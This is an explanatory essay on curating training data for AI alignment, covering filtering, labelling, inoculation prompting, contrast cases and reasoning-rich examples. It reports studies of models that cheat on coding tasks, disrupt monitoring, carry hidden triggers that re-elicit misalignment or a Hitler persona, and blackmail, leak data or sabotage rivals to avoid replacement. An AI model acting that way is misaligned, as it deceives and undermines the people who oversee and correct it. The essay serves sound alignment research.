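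How long the effect lasts probably depends on the later training. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's models, which had no safety training, showed almost no benefit in realistic tests. The benefit may therefore last better when later training rewards the same kind of behaviour the documents encourage. Anthropic's test does not show how well the effect of stories would last without the other documents.

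Someone also still has to choose the role model when the stories are fictional. Anthropic wrote the constitution that defines good conduct in these stories, and a language model wrote the stories, so they may reflect some of that model's leanings. Another weakness of an invented role model is that the author decides how everything turns out. A real manager who lets her juniors answer will sometimes lose a client over it, and her record includes those losses. If honesty always benefits the characters in the stories, a model could learn to be honest for the sake of the benefit. A curator could guard against this by including stories in which the character tells the truth, loses the client and explains why it would do the same again.

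## Bad examples: removing, labelling and framing them

Curators can commission stories that show good conduct, but most training data comes from other sources, and some of it shows people bullying, lying or cheating. Curators can remove these bad examples, or keep them and label them as bad. A newer method, inoculation prompting, also keeps the examples but changes the instructions before them to include a request for the bad conduct.

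### What filters delete

The filter that needs the least compute is a blocklist, which deletes every document that contains a banned word or phrase. Tice and colleagues used one to remove documents about AI from one model's training data. A blocklist can run over trillions of words, but it ignores meaning. If the firm bans the phrase "let me jump in here", the filter deletes the thread in which a senior apologises for having used it, but keeps every thread in which he interrupts in other words.

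A toxicity classifier is a model trained on texts that people have rated for rudeness or abuse. It gives each new text a score, and the curator deletes everything above a threshold. A classifier can use some context, but its scores reflect its raters' ideas of what is rude. Lowering the threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text.

Both methods can mistake text about abuse for abuse, since someone who describes an insult usually repeats it. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that filtering a large web collection had removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. A filter meant to remove examples of wrong conduct can therefore also reduce the range of viewpoints in the data, which is harder to notice.

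*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) measured how filtering training data affects the finished model. Filtering out toxic text made the model produce less of it but also made the model worse at recognising it, which is a problem if the model will later moderate a forum. Filtering for quality also made the model worse at recognising toxicity and, surprisingly, made it produce more toxic text.

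Filters also do badly when the bad conduct is common. Suppose seniors interrupt in 90 of every 100 threads, and the firm's filter catches 80% of the interruptions and deletes no good threads. It removes 72 threads and leaves 28, of which 18 still show an interruption. The share falls only from 90% to 64%, so drafting software that picks the most likely continuation will still interrupt every time. The filter would have to catch more than 80 of the 90 interruptions to change that. On the open web, where most text is not abusive, the same filter would leave little abuse behind, and the main worry would be the harmless text it deletes.

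### Why some toxic text can help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, questioned whether developers should remove toxic text from pretraining data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs for each mixture. Up to 20%, more 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards.

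Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. It represents many of them as directions in the space of its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so E_i is 0 if the concept does not overlap with any other and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with twelve concepts and only four dimensions, the average E_i could not fall below 0.43. A concept that was rare in the training data began with high entanglement, which dropped as the researchers added examples of it.

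Overlap between directions matters for steering, a technique that pushes the model's internal activity away from an unwanted direction while it writes. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language, a push of size 1 against toxicity also pushes against medical language by 0.8. With less overlap, a developer can push harder against toxicity and disrupt other language less.

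The table shows toxicity scores on ToxiGen, a test that includes hostile text about minority groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

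Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering had very little effect on prediction, so it is the more useful comparison. With steering, a 10% share of 4chan data in the training set worked best, and above that the steered models became more toxic again. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

The benefit depends on a later treatment, and a pretrained model released without it would be more toxic. The models were also small, and abuse on 4chan is easy to recognise. It is much less clear that extra examples of a subtle norm, such as who may interrupt whom, would give a model a direction that anyone could find and use to steer it. OpenAI's researchers cite the result as a possible parallel to their own puzzling finding that stories about badly behaved AI sometimes improved a model.

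### Labels in the training text

A label lets a model learn what bad conduct looks like without treating it as the normal way to behave. Suppose a share s of the training text is bad. Ordinary training fits the mixture

p(x) = s · p(x | bad) + (1 − s) · p(x | good)

and the model produces bad text about as often as it met it. If each text carries a marker for good or bad, the model can learn the two parts separately. In use, the developer puts the "good" marker in front of every request, and the model draws on the good part. Tomek Korbak and colleagues applied this idea, called conditional training, to pretraining in 2023.

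Li and colleagues compared their approach with two labelling methods from other researchers. One method attached a toxicity score to each text, and the other added an opening sentence stating whether the text was toxic. A model trained on clean text without labels scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, while the labelled versions scored 22.0 and 19.0. The labels helped much less on a second test, which uses sentence openings that tend to draw out abuse. There the labelled versions scored 28.3 and 30.1, and the model trained on clean text scored 31.2. Li and colleagues also object that such labels add artificial strings to the language the model learns.

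Pratyush Maini and colleagues used rewriting as well as tags in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and Korbak's as evidence that explanatory descriptions in pretraining can improve a model's alignment. Rewriting can explain why an example is bad. If the firm only tags a thread "bad", the tag doesn't show whether the fault was the interruption, the senior's tone or his figures. A rewritten thread could explain that the client was in no hurry and the junior had the right answer.

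Labelling relies on the same detection as filtering, so it suffers from the same errors. If the firm's labeller missed a fifth of the interruptions, 18 of the 28 threads marked "considerate" would contain an interruption. Labelling also creates a risk that filtering avoids, because anyone who can put the "bad" marker in a prompt can use it to ask for the bad conduct.

### How unmarked bad examples spread

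Training on a narrow set of bad examples can affect far more than the conduct they show. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on requests for help with Python code, to which the assistant always replied with insecure code that users had not asked for, without mentioning the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

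Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but gave users a legitimate reason to ask for them, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned. Since the second contained the same answers as the harmful dataset, the code alone cannot have caused the misalignment. An assistant that slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but supplying them to a teacher who asks is helpful. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that training examples are evidence about the character who produced them.

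Later work found the effect with many other kinds of data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it for bad advice in several fields, but not for good advice in the same fields. Subtly wrong advice, which curators are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Bad data written by people rather than by a model caused the effect only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Experiments on synthetic data may therefore exaggerate the danger from ordinary human mistakes.

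Malice cannot be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned in unrelated conversations. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers suggest that the model somehow perceives bad intent in the odd answers. The model may instead infer a character who enjoys defying expectations and might defy moral ones too.

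The length of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models at intermediate points in training and found that they mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early could avoid most of the misalignment. The researchers could not examine GPT-4o at intermediate points, but reducing its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the task.

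### How much bad data it takes

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested GPT-4o with different proportions of incorrect training data. Performance and safety had already dropped sharply at 10% incorrect data, and the researchers warn of a much steeper decline beyond 10% to 25%.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a standard set of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, can miss most of the misalignment in models trained partly on insecure code. They mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the data. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up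 as little as 5%.

The researchers call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when the prompt has something in common with the bad examples. They also trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

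Estimates of what proportion of bad data is safe may differ so much because only some datasets give the model a cue to which examples are bad. If the context shows which ones are bad, a model can confine the bad conduct to that context and behave well elsewhere. If right and wrong answers follow the same kinds of request, the model has no such cue, and the damage shows up everywhere. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly. In either case, a low rate of bad answers on standard questions is poor evidence that a small amount of bad data did no harm.

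Good data works better when it comes after the bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful conversations and found that GPT-4o then behaved almost perfectly on the standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate of misaligned answers was still about ten times higher, but only 0.4%. That would be acceptable for many uses, though perhaps not for a coding assistant, which receives such prompts all day.

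### Learning to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model can produce its own bad examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved more widely. Dubiński and colleagues note that this model was misaligned in some contexts but not others after further training on human feedback, much like their own models.

*Shallow Beliefs* independently reproduced the main result with a simple public set-up, using four or five training runs for each condition. Models that earned rewards by cheating became more misaligned on other tests. Inoculation prompting and training on tasks that were harder to cheat on both reduced the problem. The synthetic documents excusing such cheating did not reduce it, even though the models seemed to have accepted the idea when tested. The documents also made the models somewhat more misaligned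 before any cheating began, mainly on a test of whether they would disrupt monitoring.

It is odd that the documents failed, because inoculation prompting also changes what cheating means to the model. One difference is that inoculation prompting puts an explicit instruction to cheat in every training example, while a belief learned from earlier documents may not affect how the model handles the current task.

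### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting resembles the control dataset in which users asked for insecure code. The curator leaves the bad answers unchanged but adds an instruction that requests the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. Tan and colleagues published the method in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who had developed it separately, published it at the same time in *Inoculation Prompting*.

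In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to use both. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

They think this works because training changes a model most on examples to which it assigned a low probability. Suppose the e-mail model interrupts with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a number that training can raise. The penalty for a thread with an interruption is −log p, and the push on z is 1 − p. If the model would have interrupted 10% of the time, the push is 0.9. If the instruction "Answer before the junior does" raises that to 95%, the push is only 0.05, one eighteenth as large. Training then does little to make the model more likely to interrupt in general.

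The experiments mostly support this account. Tan and colleagues found that prompts had to describe the behaviour to work, and that a similarly worded prompt without the description failed. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour before training usually gave the best protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model had never learned to follow instructions, so no prompt drew out the behaviour.

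The benefits can be large. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one about unusual tastes, with the single prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a fall from about 7% to 0.3% or less in models with 6.9 billion parameters, whether or not the models had also trained on documents about well-behaved AI. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites MacDiarmid's finding that the method cut misalignment from cheating by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

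Wichers and colleagues showed that a model can also learn something useful from bad answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on coding solutions that all cheated by writing in the expected test result. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had probably learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid Python, without learning to cheat.

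But a prompt prevents only the behaviour it covers. Tan and colleagues' models no longer behaved like villains in general, yet they still wrote insecure code when nobody asked for it. If a firm added the same prompt to its e-mail archive, its model might still interrupt juniors even if it didn't bully everyone.

Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The method is unreliable when the model refuses to follow the instruction, as safety-trained models do with hate speech. In reinforcement learning, the prompt can also lead a model to try the bad strategy more often.

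### Failed replications and hidden triggers

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated and extended seven experiments from the two original papers. As a control, they also trained models with a fixed prompt unrelated to the behaviour, such as a fact about Venus. Both original papers had tried unrelated prompts and found them much less effective than real inoculation prompts. In most of the repeated experiments, however, unrelated prompts suppressed some of what the model learned. A model that sees the same sentence in every training example can tie its new habits to that sentence and show them less when it is gone. This affects good habits as well as bad ones, and the real inoculation prompts often suppressed both.

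To test this, the researchers reworded the inoculation prompts in thousands of ways, so that the model could not rely on one fixed sentence. The good habits mostly returned, but in most cases the bad ones did too. With insecure code, the prompt about general misalignment had no effect. A prompt that asked directly for insecure code worked, but perhaps only because it left the model with almost nothing to learn. The researchers also had trouble reproducing the coding experiment of Wichers and colleagues, and got inconclusive results.

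Riché and Warncke used weaker models than some of the original work and only one training run for each result. They believe inoculation is real and the earlier findings point in the right direction, but that part of the measured effect comes from changing the prompt between training and testing.

Sycophancy has proved harder to inoculate against than it first appeared. Wichers and colleagues measured how often a model agreed with a user's wrong answer and found that most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced this. But a model may stop agreeing with wrong answers without having learned to give the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the task to block shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user.

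The more serious problem is that misalignment can remain after training and be triggered by other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with harmless prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers, although it had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

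In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same unusual format as the 90 answers. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when they had no system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With the training prompt restored, the successfully inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

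Even the dataset in which users asked for insecure code for teaching was less harmless than it had seemed. When a question came with a note about preparing material for a class, GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Current reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable, because the model trains on its own answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself, harmless variants of the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misalignment. The exact prompt still triggered it in about 12% of answers, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers. The same change did not help a Qwen model, so it is not a general solution.

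Other researchers are trying to find or remove these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces, and that this similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than wording did. A curator with access to the model's internals could use this to decide which prompts to test. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, report that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer alike with and without a cue, reduces the remaining misalignment and needs few resources. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, trace both the triggers and the loss of good habits to using one prompt on every example, and propose a more selective version.

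Riché, Tan and colleagues replace the prompt with a small add-on that they first train to misbehave. They attach it during the main training and then remove it. This worked for hate speech, which the model would not have produced on request, and the simplest version left far fewer triggers than a prompt did. On average over nine experiments, the method compared well with others, but the margin is uncertain. The versions that suppressed bad habits most strongly usually preserved less of the good ones.

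### When each answer fits

Toxic posts helped Li and colleagues' models, while insecure code damaged Betley's, largely because the posts came in pretraining and the code in fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns a bad example as something that somebody on the web wrote, and later training can still teach it how its own character differs. In fine-tuning, it learns the example as the assistant's own conduct. A curator can therefore keep a good deal of ugly text in pretraining, preferably labelled if the labels can be accurate, but should be much stricter about conversations in which the assistant misbehaves.

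Removal suits bad examples that are rare, easy to recognise and otherwise useless, such as the poisonous fish recipes. Labelling or rewriting is better when the model must be able to recognise the conduct, as a moderator must recognise abuse. Inoculation is for data whose examples mix good and bad. The firm's archive is like this, because the e-mail model learns about clients, prices and house style from the same threads that teach it interruption. The firm could train on the archive with varied instructions asking for the senior to answer first, then on a smaller set of threads in which juniors finish. It should test the result on both neutral messages and messages that mention rank. If the bad conduct comes from a task that rewards cheating, the firm should fix the task first, since inoculation would leave that reward in place.

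Removing bad examples also does not supply good ones. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts of ethical tests, after removing every one in which the assistant gave in to temptation. The model's rate of misconduct on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers in the training transcripts also discussed its values and its reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

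## Choosing scenarios and giving reasons

Good examples can still teach the wrong rule if several rules fit them. Three rules fit the e-mail in the firm's archive: "seniors may interrupt juniors", "whoever knows the client answers" and "men may interrupt women". Ten more years of the same e-mail would not have determined which one the model learned. A curator can add scenarios in which the rules lead to different choices, and can explain why the people in the examples act as they do.

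### One set of preferences, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanations on a deliberately trivial subject, using chat transcripts in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. An assistant with these tastes might value cheap things that anyone can buy, favour American products, or simply like those cheeses.

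The researchers wrote two Model Specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. For each spec, they generated synthetic documents discussing it and trained a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on them, a step they call model spec midtraining. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

The two copies also gave different answers on subjects other than cheese. The first preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed the values less strongly, so the explanation and the examples both contributed.

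This helps a curator who wants to control what a model learns from her examples. It also means that someone who read only the cheese transcripts could not have predicted the finished model's political outlook.

### What one contrast case can do

A short calculation, made up for illustration and not taken from any of these studies, shows why more cheese transcripts would not have separated the two values. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two explanations after a new observation:

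odds after = odds before × P(observation | first explanation) / P(observation | second explanation)

Suppose affordability and patriotism each predict every cheese choice with probability 0.9. Each choice then multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so odds that start even stay even no matter how many choices are added. In a contrast case, the assistant chooses a cheap foreign cheese over an expensive American one. If affordability predicts this choice with probability 0.9 and patriotism with probability 0.1, that one case shifts the odds to nine to one in favor of affordability.

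Explanatory documents change the odds before the model sees any examples. If they make affordability four times as likely as patriotism, the odds are still four to one after ten ambiguous choices. But a single contrast case that favours patriotism shifts the odds to nine to four in its favour.

The calculation helps to explain why Baines and colleagues could undo the effect of their charter documents by changing only 2% of the fine-tuning examples, although training a network is not the same as applying Bayes' rule. Those were the only examples in which following the charter and picking the cheapest crew led to different choices, and all of them favoured the cheapest crew. The effect was weaker when the 2% favoured the charter instead. A model given documents about cheap crews then still chose the cheapest one 46% of the time, down from 92%.

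The conflicting examples also made the charter-trained model follow the charter less often as the price of doing so rose. Without them, it had followed the charter at about the same rate whatever the price.

The firm could tell its three rules apart with two new threads. In one, a senior woman who knows the client wants to interrupt a junior man. In the other, a senior man who has never met the client wants to interrupt a junior woman who has handled the account for years. The rule about seniority permits both interruptions, the rule about knowing the client permits only the first, and the rule about men and women permits only the second. If the curator marks the first interruption as fine and the second as wrong, only the rule about knowing the client fits.

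It is the only one of those three rules that fits, but a fourth, "Seniors who know the client may interrupt", fits as well. Contrast cases can separate only the rules that somebody has thought of, so she would have to think of this fourth rule and then add a third thread, with a junior who knows the client and a senior who doesn't, to rule it out.

### Finding the wrong rule in a classifier

Researchers have mostly used contrast cases to test already trained models. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), a dataset made for this purpose, contains 12,000 short narratives that paid workers wrote around everyday norms. Each has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, a character's intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. The dataset also supplied part of Delphi's training data.

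In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie, and the norm is that people keep their pets on a leash. In the moral version, he walks her on a leash for an hour, and she comes home exhausted. In the immoral version, he lets her run free, and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. Both actions serve the same intention, so a model cannot use the intention to tell which action is moral.

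Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify actions as moral or immoral. For one test, they held out the stories whose two actions were worded most similarly. The classifier was right 80% of the time when given only the action, 87% when also given the norm, and 90% when given the situation and intention as well. Adding the consequence raised its accuracy to 99%.

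The classifier may have reached that last figure without judging the actions themselves, because it scored 98% to 99% even when it saw only the action and its consequence. The workers had tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could get nearly everything right by checking whether the ending sounded pleasant. A curator who wants a model to judge the act itself would need stories in which James keeps his dog on the leash and something still goes wrong.

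Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested such classifiers by editing the first 333 rows of the dataset in four ways. He replaced the norm with an irrelevant or misleading one. He reworded actions to hint at a verdict, for instance changing "throwing away children's clothes" to "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children". He swapped the characters' genders and names. He also changed details of the situation to reverse the right answer, and this last group of edits are contrast cases in the strict sense.

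Accuracy was 99.8% before the edits. Misleading norms lowered it only to 98.8%, and swapping genders and names made a negligible difference. The slanted wording lowered it to 77%. The contrast cases lowered it to as low as 51%, with edits as small as three to five words.

The 51% accuracy, down from 99.8%, is the lowest result. Accuracy across all the edited stories was about 84%. The edits behind the 51% score reversed every right answer, so a classifier whose answers stayed the same would have scored close to zero. The classifier seems to have changed its answer in about half the cases where it should have, so the score probably shouldn't be read as guessing between two answers.

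Fitzgerald did this work in four weeks for a course on AI alignment. He judged for himself which edits reversed a verdict, and other people might disagree with some of those judgments. The classifiers are also much weaker than current language models. Still, his result and the suspicious 99% both support the conclusion that a high score on ordinary test stories does not show which rule a classifier has learned. He recommends training models to ask for missing context and filtering out descriptions that already imply a verdict.

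### Refusing in near-copies of the test

Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people in test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A model could, for example, sabotage a rival AI system or avoid a shutdown. Training on the 10,000 transcripts of good conduct drawn from these scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

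This is a surprisingly small gain from 30 million tokens of good behaviour in nearly the same situations. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, worked even worse. The researchers think the model's scores were a poor guide to good conduct in such cases.

The transcripts suggest a reason. In one, an AI that inspects damaged boats has a chance to sabotage a faster but less careful competitor. It declines, but nearly all of its answer is about which system makes boats safer. A model trained on this transcript could learn to care about boat safety, or to refuse sabotage only when its own system has the better safety record.

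The team then generated the answers with added instructions, which it removed before training. The best instructions told the model to consider the role of AI agents in the world, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against rules it found unjust while leaving the final decision to humans. These instructions produced the answers with reasons that reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The team repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the benefit of adding reasons.

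Another instruction told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Keeping that instruction in the training data, in front of well-behaved answers, reduced misconduct further. This is the opposite of inoculation prompting. A ruthless instruction makes a good answer less likely, so training has to push the model harder towards giving one.

Even so, the researchers do not recommend training on near-copies of a test. Doing so reduced blackmail in the tests but did not reduce misconduct on a broader automated assessment. This leaves the developer with a test that no longer detects the problem, though most of the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its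 training. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Advising someone else

In the most efficient dataset in Anthropic's experiments, the user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. Usually, breaking a rule or getting around some form of oversight would help the user achieve a reasonable goal.

In one example, a power grid is under attack from ransomware. Staff must approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network, because an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. The attacks now move faster than staff can approve defences, so the grid's security architect asks Claude what the new limit should be. Claude declines to name a number, since it lacks knowledge of the grid and the decision belongs to the people responsible for it. It suggests finding out why the earlier response failed, allowing automatic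 actions that are easy to undo, and speeding up approvals.

Three million tokens of such conversations improved the test results as much as the 85-million-token set had. The model trained on advice also did best on the broader assessment. It could not have done so by copying actions, because the conversations contained no blackmail and no tools for carrying it out.

The team produced the conversations in six steps:

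1. Divide Claude's constitution into short sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

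Step 4 deals with scenarios that no real user would write. The researchers complained that users in the drafts introduced themselves by name and wrote long, well-organised messages, whereas real people tend to give too little context. In some prompts, the user also claimed that the model had information it could not see. The model's answers then disputed that premise instead of addressing the dilemma, so these examples provided no training on the dilemma.

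The researchers then tested the process without some of these steps. Leaving out step 4 raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the final comparison with a written statement of principles, raised it to 19%, close to the 22% the model had started with. Conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore did very little without that comparison, and a curator with limited time should work on the answers before refining the questions.

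The quality of these answers also depended on which model wrote them. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 rather than the more capable Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in the tests. That seems prudent, because a student model can easily pick up a teacher's traits.

### Varying the training environments

Varied training tasks can help even when the variation has nothing to do with ethics. Most of the chats in Anthropic's earlier safety training contained a harmful request and little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues left the users' messages in these chats unchanged but added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of the prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable.

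The model's conduct in the blackmail tests improved faster when reinforcement learning included the altered tasks than when it used only the plain chats. The researchers call the reduction in misconduct substantial in their introduction, but small but significant in their detailed results, which is the safer description.

If every safety example is a plain chat, then "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in plain chats" fit the data equally well. Adding unused tools to some of the examples rules out the second rule. This works like a contrast case, except that the right answer stays the same while an irrelevant detail changes. The firm could similarly include threads from different offices, in different formats and from different times of day, so that its model does not tie good manners to any of these.

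To vary the documents about Claude's constitution, the team had Claude list a hundred types of document, split each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI, and write several documents for each subtype. Some criticised the constitution. The best documents either imitated ordinary web writing or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might discuss her country's constitution.

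Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than questions and answers with the same information did. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents and uses chats to learn how an assistant behaves. A chat full of unfamiliar facts might teach it that the assistant makes things up.

### Explaining first and demonstrating later

Li and colleagues tested their method on the same kind of misconduct as in Anthropic's blackmail tests. A model works as a company's e-mail agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee.

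The researchers wrote a spec about how an AI should regard its own survival. It covered how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why it is risky to let the end justify the means when one's knowledge is limited. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations, each with one question and one answer. None of these conversations resembled a long task with tools.

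The table shows how often the models misbehaved as e-mail agents. In the comparison condition, the researchers did not train the models on the documents and fine-tuned them on conversations whose answers included written reasoning about the spec.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

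Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these results. This may partly explain why OpenAI's models gained so little from documents about well-behaved AI, since OpenAI didn't train them on safety conversations afterwards.

With 41 million tokens of documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach a given level of conduct, depending on the model and on whether the fine-tuning conversations included reasoning. That comparison doesn't count the documents, so the reduction matters most to developers who find good conversations hard to produce.

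Li and colleagues report an exception. When they increased the fine-tuning set towards 80,000 conversations with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B behaved almost perfectly with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. They acknowledge that their method may add little for developers who do a lot of reasoning training. This part of the study also used only one training run per condition.

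Baines and colleagues found another limit. Their charter had seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five. Documents about the charter helped their models somewhat with the other two. This benefit shrank when the researchers replaced every worked example of those two clauses in the documents with general descriptions, so part of it had come from the examples rather than from explanation.

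They got a more discouraging result with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends in two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Documents described eight rules of the language, but the fine-tuning examples used only four. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the other four less often, which surprised the researchers. This is possibly because examples that never use a rule are weak evidence against it. If so, a firm that explains ten rules of courtesy to a model but demonstrates only five may make the model less likely to follow the other five.

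### Bare rules, more rules or reasons

People who write specifications for AI disagree about how much to rely on rules. A rule is easy to check, but it may not cover a new situation. A model that understands the rule's purpose might work out what to do in that situation, or it might find the purpose vague enough to justify almost anything. According to Li and colleagues, this disagreement explains some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, and people had settled it mostly by philosophical argument.

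The researchers compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the reasons and values behind each one. The third split each rule into many detailed sub-rules, and was as long as the second. The researchers used the same amount of training data for each spec.

Both longer specs led to better conduct than the bare rules. They differed most clearly in how often they allowed what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. With the bare rules, the rate was 20% in Qwen2.5-32B and 6% in Qwen3-32B. The spec with more detailed rules reduced the rates to 12% and 2%, and the one with reasons reduced them to 2% and 0%.

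The firm's rule "let colleagues finish" can be misused this way. A model might decide that a junior who has promised an answer by noon has already finished. That would be harder to justify if the rule also explained its purpose, which is to let juniors learn to handle clients themselves. A more detailed rule about promises would also block that excuse, but it might not block others.

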